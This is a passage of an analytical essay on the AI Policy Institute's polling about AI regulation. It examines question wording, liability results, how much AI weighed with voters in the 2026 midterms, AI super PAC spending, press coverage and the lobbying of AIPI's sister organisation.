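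A September 2024 poll gives some idea of how fuller objections might affect support for AI regulation. AIPI wrote it with Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation then at the Mercatus Center. It asked about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols and audits from developers of large models. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results for 1,018 likely California voters. On the first question, which included a short case for each side, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. After a fuller set of arguments, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. When AIPI added the names of prominent people and groups on each side, the result was 48% to 33%, so the lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15. The names may account for part of that drop, and agreeing with one side's arguments differs somewhat from supporting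 a bill. AIPI took its headline from the first question, which produced the most favourable result.

Competition with China is one of the main arguments against slowing American AI companies down. America's New Majority Project, another polling organisation, found that Americans can become less supportive of limits on AI development when they consider that China might take the lead. AIPI more often presents China as a reason for restrictions. In *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills* (2026), AIPI reported support of 60% to 66% for three bills to tighten controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with 13% to 15% opposed. These results provide little evidence of voters' views on rules for American developers, since a voter may want both tight export controls and no licensing at home.

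### Who should make the rules

Thierer's main request to Congress was preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own rules. AIPI calls it the weakest proposal in the June 2026 survey, because only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let them regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation".

AIPI adds the 50% in the middle to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. It could equally have added them to the 16% and reported that 66% would accept an end to state rules, either now or once Congress had acted. The survey is good evidence that the public opposes barring state laws without replacing them, but not that it opposes the Senate draft of September 2026, which would have combined preemption with federal safety rules.

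### Liability for harm

YouGov finished the interviews for AIPI's first liability poll two days before Hawley and Blumenthal announced their framework, and AIPI released the results eleven days after the announcement. Of 1,118 voters, 73% thought AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create and 11% thought they should not, according to AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* (2023).

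Before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The caller had used software from ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. AIPI surveyed 1,103 voters on February 12 and reported in *American Voters Support Liability For Companies That Produce Political Deepfakes* that more than 80% would hold ElevenLabs liable.

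AIPI's list of results, further down the same page, shows 66% for holding ElevenLabs liable and 14% against. The figure above 80% comes from a general question, on which 84% said that companies should be liable if people use their models to generate fake political content, and 4% disagreed. AIPI seems to have reported the general result as if it were about ElevenLabs. The correct figure is still a large majority, but it is 18 points lower. People were more willing to support liability as a principle than to apply it to a named company in a case where someone else had chosen to make the calls. Support for legislation fell in between, at 70% to 13%.

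The release has a similar problem with a question about biological weapons. If someone used an AI model to help create a virus, 67% would hold the model's developer liable. AIPI's opening paragraphs describe another 13% as wanting only the individual to be liable, but its list describes them as saying that the company should not be. These positions differ because a person could want to excuse the company without having decided who else should be liable.

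None of these questions defines "liable". Under a fault standard, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In the New Hampshire case, a court would ask whether ElevenLabs had adequate safeguards against cloning a politician's voice. Under strict liability, the company would pay even if its safeguards were adequate. The 73% could include both voters who want to punish carelessness and voters who want companies to pay for every harm. The results also don't show how people would divide responsibility between the developer and the user, or whether they think a developer that had passed a government test should still be open to lawsuits.

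Supporters and opponents of actual bills disagree over these details. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* reports that Thierer criticised the "open-ended liability provisions" in a draft bill Senator Marsha Blackburn released in 2026. Thierer is open to narrower liability rules, so he could have answered yes to AIPI's 2023 question and still opposed Blackburn's bill. Opponents of federal approval sometimes cite liability too. One of the Maryland survey's arguments against testing was that the law already holds companies liable for harm, and 62% of respondents found it convincing.

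AIPI does not appear to have run a poll on any later federal liability bill. None of the releases on its website in early December 2026 covers one, and neither the January 2025 nor the June 2026 questionnaire includes a direct question about whether developers should pay for harm. The closest later poll was on SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general sue developers for violations, but a voter could have supported that bill for its audits alone.

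## AI as an election issue, and how Colson took the polls to Congress and the press

Colson argues that voters in both parties want AI regulated, so politicians stand to gain by supporting regulation. AIPI made the same argument in its early releases, writing that majority support for slowing AI down gave politicians an incentive to back such policies. In the same passage, it conceded that AI still mattered less to voters than other topics, because the technology's effects had so far been only moderate. Colson's argument depends on how much weight voters give AI compared with other issues.

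There is good independent evidence that this majority exists. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. They differed more over pace, as about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

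### A choice between two imagined candidates

On January 15, 2024, AIPI asked 1,021 voters to choose between two candidates for office in their district. One supported regulating AI because its risks are so large, and the other wanted the government to leave AI alone because its economic benefits could be so significant. The candidate who supported regulation won 76% to 24%, with the support of 71% of Republicans, according to AIPI's *New Poll*.

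Those two shares add up to 100%, so AIPI apparently offered no "not sure" answer. The same is true of a question about the future, on which 73% expected AI to become a more important political issue for them and 27% expected it to become less important. Respondents who expected no change apparently had to choose one of those two answers.

Many people chose "not sure" when AIPI let them. When asked whether they trusted Biden or Trump more on AI, 36% did not know, 32% chose Biden, 29% chose Trump and 3% trusted both equally. AIPI's margin of error of 5.1 points implies an effective sample of about 370 people, so sampling error could explain Biden's 3-point lead, but not the 76% to 24% result.

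Colson interpreted the result about trust as a sign that voters were not polarised over AI, but they may not have thought about it yet. A later poll is stronger evidence for his view because AI had been in the news for months by October 2026. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted to do a better job on AI, and 49% said neither, the highest such share among thirteen issues. Democrats had 26% and Republicans 19%.

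AIPI also showed its 2024 respondents quotations from politicians, without naming the speakers, and asked whether each one made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Senator Ted Cruz's remarks, which AIPI described as dismissive of concerns about AI, did worst, while quotations from both parties in favour of responsible regulation did well. AIPI gave no figures for this test in its release. Leaving out the names is a fair way to test the words themselves, but voters in an election know who is speaking, and support for federal AI measures has tended to depend on whether people share the party of the president behind them.

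The choice between candidates has the same limitation. AIPI's two candidates differed only on AI, while real candidates also differ on party, taxes, immigration and much else. In AIPI's survey of competitive House districts two years later, 95% of the Republicans who had voted in 2024 said they had chosen Trump, and 94% of the Democrats said they had chosen Kamala Harris. A Republican who likes the idea of regulating AI would often have to vote for a Democrat to act on it, and few would do that over AI alone.

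Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI decides the votes of a certain share of the electorate, and that these people divide as AIPI's respondents did. The candidate who favours regulation then gains a lead of

share who vote on AI × (0.76 − 0.24)

If the share is 10%, the lead is about 5 points, enough to decide many close races, but at 1% it is only about half a point. Both figures overstate the effect, because some of these people would have voted for that candidate anyway.

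### The battleground polls

In January 2026 AIPI surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts where it expected toss-up midterm races, and in February it surveyed 3,969 in eight states where it expected competitive Senate races. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% in both surveys preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation.

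AIPI put the same choice to a national sample that June and got 78% to 8%, so voters in close races seem to want much the same as everyone else. Guardrails also beat a ban in the House districts, but by a smaller margin, 64% to 22%, as AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026) show. The House figures combine all ten districts. Each district had about 283 respondents on average, so the margin of error for a single district would be near 7.6 points.

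None of the 28 questions in the House survey covered how much AI mattered to respondents' votes or whether a candidate's position on it could change them. AIPI accurately titled the release "Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails", but a member of Congress in a close race would also want to know how voting against guardrails would affect their chances of reelection, which the survey didn't measure.

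AIPI left some closer results out of the release. In the House districts, 49% wanted states to keep the right to set their own AI rules alongside federal ones, and 37% wanted only federal rules. On giving CAISI a basis in law, 49% were in favor and 23% were opposed, a weaker result than the national one in June.

AIPI asked about liability again in this questionnaire, after its 2024 polls. It gave respondents arguments for and against holding AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Support was 68%, with 15% opposed. In February 2024, almost the same share, 67%, would have held a developer liable for a virus, and this time respondents had read objections about frivolous lawsuits and misuse by others. AIPI then described a bill that would reduce liability for companies that voluntarily test their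 models, and 58% supported it, with 23% opposed.

### How much AI weighs with voters

Estimates of AI's salience vary widely with how many issues people may name. AP-NORC interviewed 1,119 adults from a randomly recruited panel on October 8–12, 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AI was among the most important issues for 35% of them, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters in the same poll wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress. That was half the share who wanted Congress to lower the cost of living, and about the same as the share who wanted it to investigate the Trump administration.

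Few voters choose AI when they can name only one issue. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) of 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts that May, 1% chose AI as the top priority for Congress. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal also found that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest figure of any option it offered. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure at a Newsweek event, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

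The 35% and 1% figures are compatible because just over a third of the public cares about AI when voting, but hardly anyone puts it ahead of prices. With the 1% figure, the calculation above gives the candidate who favours regulation about half a point.

A single-answer question probably understates AI's effect, though. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may answer "the cost of living". Gallup asked registered voters about data-centre construction separately in October 2026, and 30% rated it extremely important to their vote for Congress, EconoTimes reports. The figure for Iran was 47%.

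### What the midterms showed

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot contests over data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them, Mills reports. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said Democrats and Republicans in these places voted much the same way.

Data centres were also an issue in some of the largest races. Democrats who took a hard line against them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But these candidates also ran on other issues, and their party won control of Congress that year, as Chow (2026) noted in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

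The local results fit Colson's view that concern about AI crosses party lines, but they are weaker evidence of demand for the laws AIPI polls about. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups disliked "soulless" buildings where nobody seemed to work. A person can vote against a local data centre without having an opinion on testing frontier models. Such votes also tend to take place where opponents have already organised.

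*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs with AI money spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has received large donations from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

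The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected regulation. Another reason a popular position may not win votes is that a rival can adopt it too.

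In the general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI committees together spent $250 million on the elections, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Crypto accounted for about two-thirds of the $250 million.

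Stan reports that most Republicans supported by either network, Public First or Leading the Future, in the closest races lost. That looks more like a bad year for Republicans than like voters punishing opponents of regulation, because then Republicans with Public First's support should have done noticeably better than those with Leading the Future's. The results fit a weaker claim than Colson's, that supporting AI regulation does little harm to a candidate's chances and that a close association with data centres may do some.

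### Colson and the press

Colson's message to the press has changed little since 2023. In The Hill's report on the launch poll, he said there was "a broad consensus among Americans" on AI at a time when nearly every issue was polarised. In the January 2024 release, he said it was rare for so many voters, including most Republicans, to support government regulation, and that the numbers should be "a wake-up call for elected officials". He also gave interviews to the *POLITICO Tech* podcast in December 2023 and to the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

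AIPI gave several later polls to a single outlet first. TIME had the exclusive on a survey of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to build extremely powerful AI first. The wording probably raised that figure, since few people will say they oppose being careful. Asked how America should use its lead, 50% wanted to use safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted to race ahead of China.

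Colson told TIME that many people wanted to delegate AI rules to a federal agency because Congress was so slow to act, and that a recent Supreme Court ruling on agencies' powers had made this harder. TIME also repeated the 82% figure from AIPI's first poll and, like AIPI's homepage, mistakenly described it as being about "slowing down".

In July 2024 AIPI gave Politico the poll that included a question on repealing Biden's order. Robertson reported that respondents put keeping Americans safe from AI 15 points ahead of keeping a lead over China. They also preferred, by 43 points, secure models that would keep advanced AI from China to less secure ones that might protect free speech. Voters' concern about China therefore looks large or modest depending on the alternative a pollster offers. Only 33% of Trump voters wanted to ease rules on power generation for AI, and 37% were opposed, an early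 hint of the resistance that data centres met in 2026.

AIPI ran its January 2025 survey for Transformer, an AI newsletter. In Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, Colson said that leaders of both parties could go against their constituents, but that it was "very important that they know their constituents very much want this". The article overstates two results. It reports 73% support for safety mandates in general, but that is the share who preferred them to no regulation, and fewer people preferred them to a ban. It also says the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than leave it unregulated, but AIPI asked about a temporary ban on larger systems only, and just under half of respondents chose it.

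Of these outlets, only TIME reported that AIPI had a position, calling it a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path". The Hill called it a think tank that measures public opinion and offers policy expertise. Robertson called it the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute", which made it sound like a neutral pollster, and Transformer did not describe it at all. Readers of most of these outlets had no reason to look up the poll questions.

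At least one outlet, the conservative site The Blaze, read AIPI's numbers differently. Its article *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future* cited AIPI polling as evidence of emerging partisan divides over AI, with progressives more optimistic and conservatives more wary. Both readings can be right, because people who feel differently about AI can still agree that the government should regulate it.

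### Colson's organisations and Congress

AIPI's early releases included a plan to "build relationships with lawmakers" by using polls to establish AIPI as an expert on AI safety. Most of the documented contact with Congress comes from its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, which must disclose its lobbying. The network began federal lobbying in 2025 and reported spending $349,000 in the first three quarters, according to Legis1, a site that covers lobbying. Its own staff accounted for $264,000 of this, and the rest went to the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol. Filings on Congress.wiki show that the firm's lobbyists include Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah.

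These are small sums in Washington. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI $1 million and Meta $7.1 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

*Lobbying Report* (2026), a federal filing signed in July 2026, appears to cover the network's more recent work. It uses the network's usual wording about "uncontrolled superintelligence" and names three of the same Skyline lobbyists. The measures it lists include Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, several bills on AI chip exports, and funding and a legal basis for CAISI. AIPI has polled on chip exports, and three times on putting CAISI or its predecessor into law, so it was asking voters about measures its sister organisation was apparently lobbying for.

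The two organisations are open about their connection. In its release on the battleground polls, AIPI quoted Mark Beall, the network's president of government affairs, who said the results showed why "we need AI legislation now". Lobbyists must disclose the bills they worked on and the chambers of Congress they contacted, but not which members they met or whether they showed them a poll, so nobody can use the filings to trace a vote or a bill to AIPI's numbers.

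Congressional staff do not seem to have concluded that AI would decide elections. In spring 2026, 6% of senior staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. The later polls suggest that the staff were about right. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wants a House committee on AI, said that September that AI was consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, for voters he met at home.

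Foster's remark appears in LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, which also reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and Ted Cruz, whose remarks had done worst in AIPI's 2024 test, were working together on a safety bill. People with knowledge of the talks said the senators were acting mainly because of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. AIPI had by then been reporting large majorities for regulation for three years, so its polls cannot explain why the senators acted that month, though they may have made the bill look safer to support.
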